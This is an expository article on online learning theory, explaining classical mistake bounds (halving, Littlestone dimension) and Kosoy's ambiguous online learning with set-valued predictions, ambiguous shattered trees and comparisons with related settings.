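# Ambiguous online learning: mistake bounds when the data do not settle which hypothesis is correct

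## Online learning and two ways the answer can stay open

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that make predictions one after another while the data are still arriving. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, list recommendation systems and ad placement among its uses. The learner has no separate training period, so it predicts, sees what happened, and predicts again. Researchers study how many of its predictions can be wrong in the worst case.

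Classical online learning assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) drops this assumption. It allows several answers to be correct at once, and a learner may see data forever without finding out which rule is correct. Its results extend the classical ones, so this section describes the classical game first.

### The prediction game

A learner and an adversary play for N rounds. In each round, the adversary picks an instance x from a set X, the domain, and the learner predicts its label from a set Y. The adversary then reveals the correct label, and the learner has made a mistake if its prediction differs. Chase and Freitag (2018), in *Model Theory and Machine Learning*, stress that the game involves no assumption about how the instances arise, so each may depend on all of the learner's earlier predictions. The adversary is a device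 for proving guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of data, and a real application need not involve anyone hostile. Statistical learning theory instead assumes that the data are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

If every labelling were possible, the learner could not learn, because past labels would carry no information about a new instance. So the learner is given a hypothesis class H, a set of rules (hypotheses) that each assign a label to every instance. The data are realizable if some hypothesis in H fits all of them. The surviving hypotheses are those that no observation so far has contradicted. The mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the learner within N rounds.

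Suppose a sorting machine accepts parcels at or above a cut-off weight and rejects lighter ones. The learner knows that the cut-off is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, which gives eight hypotheses. Each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 7. The learner must predict "accepted" or "rejected" for each parcel before the machine acts.

### Halving

A simple strategy for such a game is the halving algorithm. The learner predicts the label that most surviving hypotheses give, breaks ties as it likes, and strikes out every hypothesis that the revealed label contradicts. If the prediction was wrong, the hypotheses that agreed with it made up at least half of the survivors, and all of them go. After m mistakes at most |H|/2^m hypotheses remain. On realizable data at least one hypothesis always remains, so m can be no larger than log₂|H|. (With more than two labels the argument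 still works. A label that lost the vote had at most half of the hypotheses behind it.)

With eight cut-offs the bound is log₂8 = 3, and an adversary can force all three mistakes. Suppose a 4-kilogram parcel arrives. Cut-offs 1 to 4 imply acceptance and cut-offs 5 to 8 imply rejection, a tie. The learner guesses "accepted", the adversary announces a rejection, and cut-offs 5 to 8 survive. For a 6-kilogram parcel, cut-offs 5 and 6 imply acceptance and 7 and 8 imply rejection. The learner guesses "accepted" and is wrong again, which leaves 7 and 8. It makes its third mistake in the same way on a 7-kilogram parcel. Only the cut-off of 8 then survives, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

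Halving is brittle, though. If the machine's scale misreads a single parcel, the learner may strike out the true cut-off and can never get it back. For such cases there is the agnostic setting, in which no hypothesis need fit the data and the learner's yardstick is the best hypothesis in the class. Its regret after N rounds is

regret = (mistakes of the learner) − (mistakes of the best hypothesis in H on the same rounds).

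Here a learner needs randomness. An adversary who can foresee every prediction can make them all wrong, while one of the two hypotheses "always 0" and "always 1" is right in at least half of the rounds, so the regret is at least N/2. Chase and Freitag describe Littlestone and Warmuth's solution. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1, and its weight shrinks by a fixed factor whenever it errs. The learner predicts each label with probability equal to that label's share of the total weight. With a well-chosen factor, the expected regret is at most √(½ · ln|H| · N). For eight hypotheses and a thousand rounds, this bound is about 32, whereas a learner can guarantee at most 3 mistakes when one of the eight is exactly right. Kosoy's theory assumes realizable data, as does the rest of this section.

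### Littlestone's trees

The halving bound depends only on the number of hypotheses, so it can be much larger than the number of mistakes a learner has to make. Suppose one of eight lockers holds a prize. The instances are lockers, and the label is 1 for the locker with the prize and 0 for the others. A learner that answers 0 until it has been wrong once makes at most one mistake, since that mistake reveals the right locker. The same holds for a million lockers, or for infinitely many, where log₂|H| gives no bound.

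Littlestone found a quantity that equals the best possible mistake bound for every hypothesis class H. It is defined using mistake trees. Each branching point of a mistake tree carries an instance, and the two edges below it carry different labels for that instance. All paths from the top to the bottom have the same length, and each path ends at a hypothesis from H that gives every label along it. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are trees of every depth.

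A tree of depth 2 for the parcels starts with a parcel of 4 kilograms. The edge "accepted" leads to a parcel of 2 kilograms, and the edge "rejected" leads to a parcel of 6. Each of these has the same two edges, so the tree has four ends. Cut-off 1 fits the path on which the machine accepts both 4 and 2 kilograms, and cut-off 3 fits the path on which it accepts 4 but rejects 2. Cut-off 5 fits a rejection at 4 and an acceptance at 6, and cut-off 7 fits a rejection at both. A third layer, with parcels of 1, 3, 5 and 7 kilograms, separates all eight cut-offs. A fourth layer would need sixteen different hypotheses, so L is 3. For the same reason, L never exceeds log₂|H| in any finite class, a bound that Bun and colleagues also state. For the lockers L is 1, because the label 1 leaves only one hypothesis.

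The adversary can use the tree to force mistakes. It presents the instance at the top, waits for the prediction, announces an edge label that differs from the prediction, and moves down that edge. The learner errs at every level, and the hypothesis at the end of the path fits every announced label. No deterministic learner can therefore guarantee fewer than L mistakes.

A learner can also guarantee at most L mistakes by using Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which resembles halving but compares groups of hypotheses by Littlestone dimension instead of size. When an instance x arrives, the learner groups the surviving hypotheses by the label they give to x, computes the Littlestone dimension of each group, and predicts the label whose group has the largest. If the survivors have dimension d, at most one group can also have dimension d. If two did, joining a tree of depth d from each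 under a new root labelled x would give a tree of depth d + 1 for the survivors, which contradicts the definition of d. A wrong prediction therefore leaves survivors of dimension d − 1 or less. The dimension starts at L and cannot fall below zero, so the learner makes at most L mistakes.

Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm can make different predictions. Suppose there are nine hypotheses, of which five give the label 1 to a certain instance and four give it the label 0. Each of the five also gives the label 1 to a different one of five further instances and 0 to the other four. The group of four hypotheses labels two other instances in all four possible ways. Each group gives the label 0 to the other group's instances. On the first instance, Halving predicts 1, the majority label. If that is wrong, the group of four remains, and Halving can make two more mistakes, for three in all.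 The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 0 because the group of four has dimension 2, while the group of five has dimension 1. It makes at most two mistakes over the whole game.

If L is finite, the best learner makes at most L mistakes, however many rounds the game lasts. If L is infinite, there is a tree of depth N for every N, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round of an N-round game. No class therefore has a mistake bound that grows like log N or √N.

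An infinite class can have a finite or an infinite L. According to Bun and colleagues, L is finite for any class that can be described by polynomial equations of a fixed degree, but may be infinite for classes described by inequalities. In the parcel example, suppose the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 8, and the parcels can have any weight. The adversary can always present a weight in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie, then contradict the learner's prediction. Some possible cut-offs always remain, so the adversary can force mistakes without limit. It can do this because it chooses the weights. If they came at random from a fixed distribution, the learner would soon narrow down the cut-off enough to err only rarely.

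One way to restrain the adversary is to let hypotheses be partial, that is, undefined on some instances. Kosoy takes this idea from Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran, who introduced it in 2021. If a partial hypothesis is true, the instances on which it is undefined cannot appear, so an instance rules out every hypothesis undefined on it, even before the learner sees the label. Mistake trees and the Standard Optimal Algorithm carry over unchanged, and L is again the smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee. For example, suppose cut-offs are real-valued and no parcel weighs within a kilogram of the true one. A 4-kilogram parcel then rules out every cut-off between 3 and 5, and its label leaves a range three kilograms wide. A second split leaves a range at most one kilogram wide, which no permissible weight can divide, so L falls from infinity to 2.

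### Ambiguity among hypotheses and within them

In all of these games the learner is uncertain because several hypotheses survive, and some of that uncertainty may never go away. If the true cut-off is 8 and no 7-kilogram parcel ever arrives, cut-offs 7 and 8 both survive to the end. This causes no mistakes, because the two cut-offs give the same label to every parcel the learner has to judge. When the adversary presents an instance on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, the revealed label rules out those that were wrong. The learner therefore gains information from its mistakes, which is why their number stays bounded when L is finite.

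Kosoy studies a different kind of ambiguity, in which a single hypothesis can allow several labels for the same instance. A multivalued hypothesis h assigns each instance x a set h(x) of allowed labels, and in each round the adversary reveals one label from the true hypothesis's set. That label rules out only the hypotheses that forbid it. A partial hypothesis is a special case, with an empty set wherever it is undefined.

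Suppose a human inspector stands behind the sorting machine and may reject any parcel for reasons of her own. Parcels below the cut-off are always rejected, while those at or above it may be accepted or rejected. If a 5-kilogram parcel gets through, the cut-off cannot be 6, 7 or 8. A rejection, however, is consistent with every cut-off, because the inspector may have made it. If an adversary rejects every parcel, all eight hypotheses therefore remain possible throughout the game, even though they disagree about almost every parcel.

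The argument behind halving fails here, because a mistake need not eliminate any hypothesis. Kosoy's learner predicts a set of labels, which counts as correct if it contains the observed label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose the true cut-off is 5 and the learner predicts that a 3-kilogram parcel could be either accepted or rejected. This is a mistake, because the true hypothesis rules out "accepted". But the parcel is then rejected, which the learner had allowed for, so the observation eliminates no hypothesis. The learner does not even find out that it erred, because the revealed label is its only feedback. A bound on the number of mistakes therefore needs a different argument, and the classical dichotomy no longer holds. Kosoy (2026), in the published version of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, proves that some classes have a mistake bound that grows roughly like √N.

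The problem would be much easier if each label were chosen at random from the allowed ones. If the inspector tossed a fair coin to decide on each parcel that the machine let through, an acceptance would soon turn up at any weight that allowed one. Kosoy contrasts her setting with work by Cohen, Mansour, Moran and Shao, who assume that the labels come uniformly at random from the allowed set. Without such an assumption, no learner can be sure of recovering the whole set, because the adversary may never show some of its members.

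### Cars, emojis and unknown syntax

Kosoy's first example is a car. The learner wants to predict the car's motion from the laws of physics and the car's design, without assuming anything about the driver. An instance is the history of the motion so far, and a label is the next configuration, which consists of the car's position, orientation and steering angle, rounded to the accuracy of the measurements. Rounding keeps the set of labels finite, as Kosoy's theory requires. For a car at rest, the allowed set contains the configuration in which it stays put and others in which the driver has stepped on the gas, but none that would require more acceleration than the car can produce. A record of gentle driving fits both a weak engine and a strong engine with a cautious driver, and this ambiguity can last for years. The same description applies to any system under an unpredictable outside influence.

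The second example is a messaging app that learns which emojis to offer. The instance is the conversation so far, and the allowed set contains the emojis that might plausibly come next. The user picks one of them, and the app learns little about the rest. People occasionally insert an emoji that makes no sense in context, which would refute the true hypothesis. Kosoy mentions that one could model this as noise but does not pursue it.

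In the third, a program must losslessly compress a file whose syntax is unknown. The instance is the text read so far, and the allowed set contains the characters that may come next. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next character has to be a second equals sign. After "2==" a digit or a letter may follow, but not "#". Knowing the allowed set saves space, because a character that the syntax forces needs no bits and one of k allowed characters needs about log₂k. If a programmer never uses some construction in a file, the learner cannot determine whether the language forbids it.

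All three could also be modelled with probabilities, but Kosoy gives two reasons for having each hypothesis assign a set of labels rather than a distribution over them. First, a probability has a natural reading as a long-run frequency only if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, or at least come from a process whose statistics do not change over time, but online learning is most useful when the process does change. A Bayesian could treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, but would then have to justify a choice of prior. Second, even where the distributions are well defined, they may be much harder to compute or learn than the sets of labels to which they give a positive probability. For example, it is easier to work out how fast a car can accelerate than how often a particular driver will floor the pedal.

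Kosoy gives a further motive for the paper in her LessWrong post *paper ambiguous online learning*, where she describes it as a step towards learners that build a model piece by piece. Such a learner needs some notion of an unfinished model, one that specifies some things and leaves others open, and a multivalued hypothesis is a candidate.

A set of allowed labels doesn't record how likely each label is. An emoji that the user picks daily and one that she picks once a year count equally as members, although an app with room for five suggestions would benefit from ranking them. Frequencies also help with compression, because a program can use them to give common characters shorter codes. Kosoy points out that hypotheses could combine sets with probabilities by assigning sets of probability distributions, but keeps to plain sets of labels for simplicity.

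## Deciding what counts as a correct prediction

When a learner predicts a single label, comparing it with the revealed one settles whether the prediction was right. A set needs a more careful rule, because it can be too small or too large. Kosoy calls the prediction on an instance x correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x),

where α is the predicted set, y is the observed label and h* is the true hypothesis.

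If y lies outside α, the learner has made an overconfidence mistake: it ruled out something that then happened. If α contains a label outside h*(x), the learner has made an underconfidence mistake: it left open something that it could have ruled out had it known h*. (The names make sense if one thinks of a larger set as a weaker claim.)

If the sorting machine with the human inspector has a true cut-off of 5 kilograms, it always rejects a 3-kilogram parcel, so the only correct prediction for that parcel is {rejected}. For a 6-kilogram parcel, the true hypothesis allows both outcomes. If the inspector rejects it, {rejected} and {accepted, rejected} are both correct, while {accepted} is an overconfidence mistake. A prediction can be wrong in both ways at once, as {accepted} is for the 3-kilogram parcel, but Kosoy counts this as a single mistake.

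The rule needs both conditions. Without α ⊆ h*(x), the learner could predict the whole label set Y in every round and never be wrong. Without y ∈ α, it could always predict the empty set, which is a subset of every h*(x). Under the full rule, a learner that knew h* could still avoid every mistake by predicting h*(x), whichever allowed label the adversary picked. The mistake count therefore measures the effect of not knowing h*, with nothing added by the adversary's freedom to choose among allowed labels.

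### Why the rule does not demand the exact set

No learner could reliably satisfy a stricter rule requiring α = h*(x), even with only two hypotheses. Suppose the learner knows that the cut-off is either 4 or 6, and the adversary sends only 5-kilogram parcels and announces a rejection each time. The exact set is {accepted, rejected} if the cut-off is 4 and {rejected} if it is 6. Every prediction is therefore wrong under at least one of the two cut-offs, so under one of them the learner errs in at least N/2 of the N rounds. Randomizing the predictions does not help, because the expected numbers of mistakes under the two cut-offs still add up to at least N.

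Under Kosoy's rule, the learner makes at most one mistake on the same problem. It predicts {rejected} for parcels of 4 or 5 kilograms until one of them gets through. As long as the machine and the inspector let none through, the prediction is correct under both cut-offs. If one gets through, the learner has made an overconfidence mistake, but it can then infer that the cut-off is 4.

For some purposes, a correct set smaller than h*(x) is better than h*(x) itself. Suppose a file's syntax allows four characters at some point, and the learner predicts only two of them. If the next character is always one of those two, a compression program needs one bit to encode it instead of two.

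This leniency is a weakness for other purposes. A learner that has only watched a gentle driver may predict gentle acceleration for years, and each prediction is correct until the driver accelerates hard. A mistake bound limits how often such mistakes can happen, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. Someone who needs a complete list of what the car could do next cannot get it from this rule, and the example of the two cut-offs shows that the observed labels alone are not enough to determine it.

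### Mistakes that the learner cannot see

The learner notices an overconfidence mistake at once, because the revealed label is missing from its prediction. It does not notice an underconfidence mistake, because that label is its only feedback.

Suppose the learner in the example with cut-offs 4 and 6 predicts {accepted, rejected} for a hundred 5-kilogram parcels, and all hundred are rejected. The learner has made no mistakes if the cut-off is 4 and a hundred if it is 6. Both cut-offs are consistent with the rejections, so even after the last round the learner cannot tell how many mistakes it has made.

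For this reason Kosoy defines mistakes relative to a hypothesis. Given a sequence of instances and labels and a hypothesis h that fits it, a mistake is a round in which the learner would have been wrong if h were true. The mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes over all sequences of length N and all hypotheses in the class that fit them. An adversary playing against a deterministic learner can therefore wait until the end to choose the true hypothesis from those that fit the data, and it will choose the one that gives the learner the most mistakes.

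### Two extreme learners

One of Kosoy's examples shows how the two kinds of mistake pull against each other. Imagine an endless row of numbered switches connected to a lamp. One switch is reliable and lights the lamp every time. Any other switch may or may not light it when someone presses it, and the learner can assume no pattern. The instance is the number of the switch, the label 1 means that the lamp lights, and the label 0 means that it stays dark. The hypothesis that switch k is the reliable one is

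h_k(x) = {1} if x = k, and {0, 1} if x ≠ k,

and the class contains h_k for every natural number k. If switch 7 fails to light the lamp, the learner can strike out h_7. If the switch works, the learner can strike out nothing, because every hypothesis allows the label 1 everywhere.

A cautious learner might predict the union of the surviving hypotheses' sets, which contains every label that at least one of them allows. This learner is never overconfident on any class, because the true hypothesis always survives and so the union contains all of its labels, including the observed one. But on the switches it can be underconfident in every round. Infinitely many hypotheses survive at all times, and all but one of them allow the label 0 at any given switch, so the learner always predicts {0, 1}. If the adversary presses the reliable switch N times, the lamp lights each time and the learner makes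 N mistakes. It detects none of them, because the observed label is always in its predicted set.

A bold learner might predict the intersection instead, which contains only the labels that all surviving hypotheses allow. The intersection lies inside h*(x), so this learner is never underconfident. On the switches it predicts {1} for each switch that has not yet failed, since that switch might be the reliable one. The adversary presses a new switch in every round and leaves the lamp dark, and the learner makes N overconfidence mistakes. The sequence is realizable, because the reliable switch can be any of those that nobody has pressed. (In other classes the surviving hypotheses may have no label in common. The intersection is then empty, and the learner is certain to be wrong.)

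Each learner makes no mistakes on the sequence that defeats the other. The bold learner's prediction {1} is always correct if someone keeps pressing the reliable switch, and the cautious learner's prediction {0, 1} is always correct if someone keeps pressing new switches that fail.

For a finite class H, the intersection learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, because each mistake lets it eliminate at least one surviving hypothesis that ruled out the observed label. The union learner has no such guarantee. Even with only two switches, one of them reliable, it errs in every round if the adversary keeps pressing the reliable one.

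A learner that mixes caution and boldness does much better on the endless row. It picks a number m and predicts {0, 1} for the first m presses of each switch, then {1} if the switch has worked every time. Once a switch fails, both labels must be allowed there, so the learner predicts {0, 1} for it from then on. It can be underconfident only about the reliable switch, during that switch's first m presses. It can be overconfident only when a switch works m times and then fails, which takes m + 1 rounds and can happen only once per switch. The learner therefore makes at most m + N/(m + 1) mistakes, a bound that is smallest when m is close to √N. For N = 10,000 and m = 99, the bound is 199 mistakes, whereas either extreme learner can make 10,000. The switches are Kosoy's example of a class whose mistake bound grows roughly like √N.

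### Other ways to score a prediction

One can also limit how many labels the learner may name, instead of penalising labels that the true hypothesis rules out. In *List Online Classification*, Moran, Sharon and colleagues (2023) have the learner predict a list of exactly k labels in each round. The adversary then reveals one label, and the learner is wrong only if that label is not on the list. Their examples include YouTube's suggested videos and a doctor's shortlist of diagnoses. They prove that the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner equals the depth of the deepest mistake tree with k + 1 edges below every branching point. At each branching point, a list of k labels must omit at least one of the k + 1 labels, and the adversary reveals an omitted label.

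In the switches example, the number of mistakes depends on the length of the list. If the learner may name only one label, the adversary can press a new switch in each round and announce the other label, so the learner is always wrong. A learner that may name two labels is always right, because its list contains every label. When the list is limited to k labels, even knowing the true hypothesis may not prevent mistakes. If that hypothesis allows k + 1 labels everywhere, the adversary can always announce one that is missing from the list.

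Longer lists also help when several labels are hard to tell apart. Moran and colleagues adapt the Perceptron, an algorithm that scores each label by a weighted sum of the instance's features and adjusts the weights after a mistake. Their version lists the k labels with the highest scores. It makes at most k(k + 1)R²/γ² mistakes, where R bounds the length of the instance vectors and γ is the smallest lead that the correct label has over the label ranked k + 1 when the weights are ideal and suitably scaled. If two wrong labels score close to the correct one, γ is small and the bound is large for k = 1, but with k = 3 all three labels fit on the list, so their close scores don't reduce γ. In the agnostic setting, a learner whose lists are longer than the class requires can make fewer mistakes than the best hypothesis, if the best hypothesis errs often enough.

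In *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2025) instead aim to predict the exact set of correct labels. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the learner predicted. Both are perfect only when α = h*(x). A prediction that satisfies Kosoy's rule has perfect precision, but it can have imperfect recall as long as it includes the label that turned up.

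The adversary with the 5-kilogram parcels cannot defeat this approach, because Cohen and colleagues do not let an adversary choose the data. They draw the labels at random, as Kosoy points out, and the instances from a fixed distribution. The learner still sees only positive examples. Cohen and colleagues mention Facebook photos in which only a few of the people are tagged. When some hypothesis fits the data, their algorithms achieve the optimal sample complexity (the number of examples needed to learn). When none does, no learner can guarantee a loss within a small fixed margin of the best hypothesis's loss, so they prove bounds in terms of a multiple of that loss instead. A University of Maryland talk announcement, *Probably Approximately Precision (Hallucination) and Recall (Mode Collapse) Learning*, applies precision and recall to language generation. A model fails on precision if it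 produces strings outside the true language, and on recall if it never produces some valid strings.

*Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) studies a setting in which more than one label can be correct. In each round, the learner predicts a single label, and the adversary then reveals the set of all correct labels. The prediction is wrong if it is not in that set. Each hypothesis also predicts a single label, and it fits the data if its label is correct in every round. In ranking, for example, a learner might rank films A, B and C for a viewer and then find out that she liked B and C but not A. Any ranking that puts A last is correct, so two of the six possible rankings are correct.

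Raman and colleagues define a Set Littlestone dimension and prove that it equals the best mistake bound for deterministic learners. They also show that a randomized learner can do far better when there are infinitely many labels. In their example, the labels are the natural numbers, each hypothesis always predicts its own fixed number, and in each round the adversary declares every number correct except one. Against a deterministic learner, the adversary excludes the number the learner is about to predict, so the learner is wrong every time. After N rounds the adversary has excluded at most N numbers, so some hypothesis has been right throughout. But a learner that picks a number from 1 to N at random hits the excluded one with probability at most 1/N per round, so it makes at most one mistake on average over the N rounds. With finitely many labels, a deterministic learner can learn any class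 that a randomized learner can. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines a dimension for set-valued feedback that closely matches the Set Littlestone dimension.

| Work | The learner's output | Feedback | When the output is correct | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Any set α of labels | One allowed label y | y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x) | The mistake bound is constant, roughly √N, or N, depending on the class |
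| Moran and colleagues | A list of k labels | One label y | y is on the list | The best deterministic mistake bound is the depth of the deepest mistake tree with k + 1 edges at every branching point |
| Cohen and colleagues | A set of labels for each instance, learned from random examples | One label at a time, drawn uniformly from h*(x) | Graded by precision and recall, with no loss only if α = h*(x) | Optimal sample complexity if some hypothesis fits, and a loss within a multiple of the best hypothesis's otherwise |
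| Raman and colleagues | One label | The full set of correct labels | The label is in the set | The Set Littlestone dimension is the best deterministic mistake bound |

The choice between these settings depends on what the prediction is for and what the learner finds out afterwards. List classification suits a messaging app with room for exactly five emojis. But if a foolish suggestion would annoy the user, the app's designer needs a rule that penalises wrong labels, which list classification does not do. Kosoy's rule penalises one foolish emoji as severely as a hundred, while precision falls with each wrong label.

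Precision and recall suit photo tagging, where missing a name matters and it is plausible to assume a random sample of photos. They would be a poor choice for the car, because a driver doesn't choose uniformly among everything the engine permits. Kosoy's rule fits both the car and the compression of a file with unknown syntax, because the number of allowed labels varies from moment to moment and needless possibilities make the prediction less useful. Set-valued feedback suits a learner that has to commit to one answer and later finds out which others would also have been correct, as in the film example.

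### Models that leave something open

Kosoy also chose this rule because she hopes for learners that build a model part by part. For the car, one part might limit only the acceleration and another only the steering. A model made of both parts allows only the motions that both permit.

Kosoy's work on robust reinforcement learning already contains a notion of a partial model. In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions and tries to maximize reward. The simplest case is the bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly among a fixed number of options. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) assigns each option a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution, and measures the learner's regret against the value that the options guarantee in the worst case over these sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025)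 extends this approach to a much wider range of decision problems. The outcome of a decision may follow any distribution in the set that the true model gives for it, and which distribution it follows may depend on everything that has happened so far. Because a model only has to include the right distribution, not identify it, the assumption that some model in the class is true becomes far more realistic.

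In this approach, however, the reward determines which parts of a model matter. Suppose a courier can take the motorway, which takes between 20 and 60 minutes, or a side road, which takes between 30 and 40. If the courier only wants to arrive early, the worst cases are 60 and 40 minutes, so the side road is better. The courier doesn't need to know the motorway's shortest time. If a customer later asks for deliveries no earlier than half an hour from now, the shortest times begin to matter, and a model without them is no longer good enough.

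Kosoy expects that building a model step by step should not depend so strongly on the reward. Her rule for a correct prediction, y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x), fits this expectation because it does not include the reward. For example, whether a prediction about the motorway is correct does not depend on what the courier wants to do with it.

In unpublished work, Kosoy found that the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which governs mistake bounds in her theory, behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts. That would help a learner that builds its model from such parts, but a good mistake bound does not make the predictions quick to compute. She says her attempts to derive efficient algorithms for learning part by part have not produced much so far, and she is more optimistic about other approaches. Her later statements do not change that assessment. The abstracts of her January 2026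 talk at the Technion and of the published version describe the rule and the resulting mistake bounds without mentioning learning by parts.

She also has reservations about predicting sets at all. She thinks her results on robust reinforcement learning suggest that predicting a single label is more natural. That problem is easier, because any learner that predicts a set α can be converted into one that predicts a label by choosing a member of α. Whenever α is correct, it contains at least the observed label and all of its members are allowed, so the chosen label is correct too. Predicting one label can be much easier than predicting a set. On the endless row of switches, a learner that always predicts 1 is never wrong and never has to find out which switch is reliable.

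## Finding how many mistakes a class forces

In the classical game, the adversary waits for the predicted label and announces a different one. This doesn't always work when the learner predicts a set, because no label can contradict the prediction {accepted, rejected}, which contains both. That prediction can still be an underconfidence mistake, but only if the true hypothesis rules out one of the two labels. The adversary therefore has to plan so that, however the learner plays, the learner has made many mistakes under some hypothesis consistent with the announced labels. Kosoy describes such plans with a new kind of mistake tree.

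### Ambiguous shattered trees

An ambiguous shattered tree for a class H starts at one node, the root, and branches downwards until every path ends at a leaf. It has the following parts:

- Every node that is not a leaf carries an instance.
- Every edge carries a label, and edges that leave the same node carry different labels.
- Exactly one of the edges that leave each node is special.
- Every leaf carries a hypothesis h from H that allows all the labels on the path to it. If the path leaves a node with instance x along an edge labelled y, then y must belong to h(x).

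The paths may differ in length, and a node may have any number of edges from one to |Y|. The same instance may also appear several times on one path, which cannot happen in Littlestone's trees because a hypothesis that assigns each instance one label cannot assign it a different label the second time.

The adversary starts at the root and presents the instance there. If the learner's prediction α leaves out the label of some edge, the adversary announces that label and moves down that edge. If α contains the labels of all the edges, the adversary takes the special edge. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf, then declares the leaf's hypothesis to be the true one. That hypothesis fits everything the adversary has announced.

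The learner makes an overconfidence mistake whenever the adversary takes an edge whose label is missing from α. This covers every edge that is not special, since the adversary takes such an edge only when its label is missing. When the adversary takes the special edge because α contains all the edge labels, the learner makes an underconfidence mistake if the leaf's hypothesis forbids one of those labels. Otherwise the round may not count as a mistake.

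Kosoy accordingly calls an edge on the path to a leaf relevant to that leaf if

- the edge is not special, or
- the leaf's hypothesis forbids the label of another edge that leaves the same node.

The learner makes a mistake at every relevant edge on the adversary's path. The rank of the tree is the smallest number of relevant edges on any path from the root to a leaf, so the adversary can force at least that many mistakes.

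The ambiguous Littlestone dimension AL of a class is the largest rank of any ambiguous shattered tree for it, or infinity if there are trees of arbitrarily high rank. A game of N rounds has room only for trees whose paths have at most N edges, and AL(H, N) is the largest rank among those. (If a path ends before the game does, the adversary fills the remaining rounds with some instance for which the leaf's hypothesis allows a label. Kosoy requires every hypothesis to have at least one such instance.)

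### Three switches

Suppose the row has only three switches, numbered 0, 1 and 2. As before, h_k allows only the label 1 (the lamp lights) at the reliable switch k and both labels at the others. In Kosoy's tree for this class, the root is assigned switch 0, and the edge labelled 1 is the special one at every node.

Suppose the adversary presses switch 0 and the learner predicts {1}. The lamp stays dark, which rules out h_0 and makes the prediction an overconfidence mistake. The adversary then presses switch 1. If the learner predicts {1} again, the lamp stays dark, and the learner has made two mistakes with h_2 as the true hypothesis. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the lamp lights and the adversary declares switch 1 to be the reliable one. The learner should then have predicted {1}, so this is a second mistake.

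Now suppose the learner begins with {0, 1}. The lamp lights, and the adversary presses switch 0 again. If the learner sticks to {0, 1}, the lamp lights again and the adversary declares h_0 true, which makes both predictions underconfident. If the learner switches to {1}, the lamp stays dark. The prediction {1} is then an overconfidence mistake, but the dark lamp also shows that switch 0 is not reliable, so {0, 1} was correct in the first round. The adversary has forced one mistake so far, and it moves on to switch 1 to force the second as before.

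The tree has five leaves:

| What happens on the path | Hypothesis at the leaf | Relevant edges |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 0 dark, switch 1 dark | h_2 | Both |
| Switch 0 dark, switch 1 lit | h_1 | Both |
| Switch 0 lit, switch 0 lit | h_0 | Both |
| Switch 0 lit, switch 0 dark, switch 1 dark | h_2 | The second and third |
| Switch 0 lit, switch 0 dark, switch 1 lit | h_1 | The second and third |

Every leaf has two relevant edges, so the rank is 2 and the adversary can force two mistakes within three rounds. Predicting {0} or the empty set does not help the learner, because every switch can light the lamp and the adversary can force a mistake immediately by lighting it. The adversary cannot force a third mistake, because a learner that predicts the intersection of the surviving sets makes at most |H| − 1 = 2 mistakes.

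The same plan works for n switches. The adversary keeps pressing one switch until it has left the lamp dark there, then moves on to the next. It stops when the number of dark presses so far, plus the number of times the current switch has lit the lamp, reaches n − 1. Each dark press was an overconfidence mistake. Each time the current switch k lit the lamp, the learner had predicted {0, 1}, which is an underconfidence mistake if h_k is true. (In her prose description, Kosoy counts these against the hypotheses for later switches. Those hypotheses allow both labels at switch k, however, and her tree correctly has h_k at the leaf.)

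The plan takes at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds. The adversary needs at most n − 1 presses on the first switch before it stops or moves on. It needs at most n − 2 on the second, because it already has one dark press, and so on down to 1. For three switches, the bound is three rounds, which is the length of the longest path in the table.

### The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee

Because the adversary can follow any tree that fits into N rounds, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than AL(H, N) mistakes. Kosoy constructs a learner, the Ambiguous Optimal Algorithm, that never makes more than AL(H, N) mistakes. The best possible mistake bound is therefore exactly AL(H, N), as the Littlestone dimension is in the classical game. If AL is finite, the bound stops growing once N is large enough for a tree of rank AL.

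A learner that randomizes its predictions may make fewer mistakes on average, but only by a limited factor. Suppose no node of the tree has more than q edges. The adversary knows the probability of each prediction, though not which one the learner will make. The original strategy picks an edge for each prediction, so there is some edge that it would pick with probability at least 1/q, and the adversary takes that edge. Each relevant edge then adds at least 1/q to the expected number of mistakes, so a tree of rank r forces at least r/q mistakes on average. The edges at a node carry different labels, so q is at most the number of labels, |Y|. With two labels, as for the switches, randomizing can at best halve the number of mistakes. For any fixed set of labels, a bound that grows with N still grows with N when the learner randomizes.

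### Comparing AL with other measures of a class

In the classical game, L never exceeds log₂|H|, but AL has no such logarithmic bound. With n switches, there are n hypotheses and AL is n − 1. For 1,024 switches, log₂|H| is 10, but the adversary can force 1,023 mistakes if the game is long enough.

The sorting machine also shows how many mistakes ambiguity can add. With eight possible cut-offs and no inspector, the learner makes at most three mistakes. With an inspector who may reject any parcel, an adversary can force seven mistakes within 28 rounds. The adversary first sends 7-kilogram parcels and rejects each one that the learner predicts could be accepted. If the cut-off is 8, all those predictions are underconfidence mistakes. As soon as the learner predicts {rejected}, the adversary lets the parcel through, which makes the prediction an overconfidence mistake and rules out the cut-off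 of 8. The adversary then does the same with 6-kilogram parcels, where predictions that allow acceptance are underconfidence mistakes if the cut-off is 7, and continues with lighter parcels.

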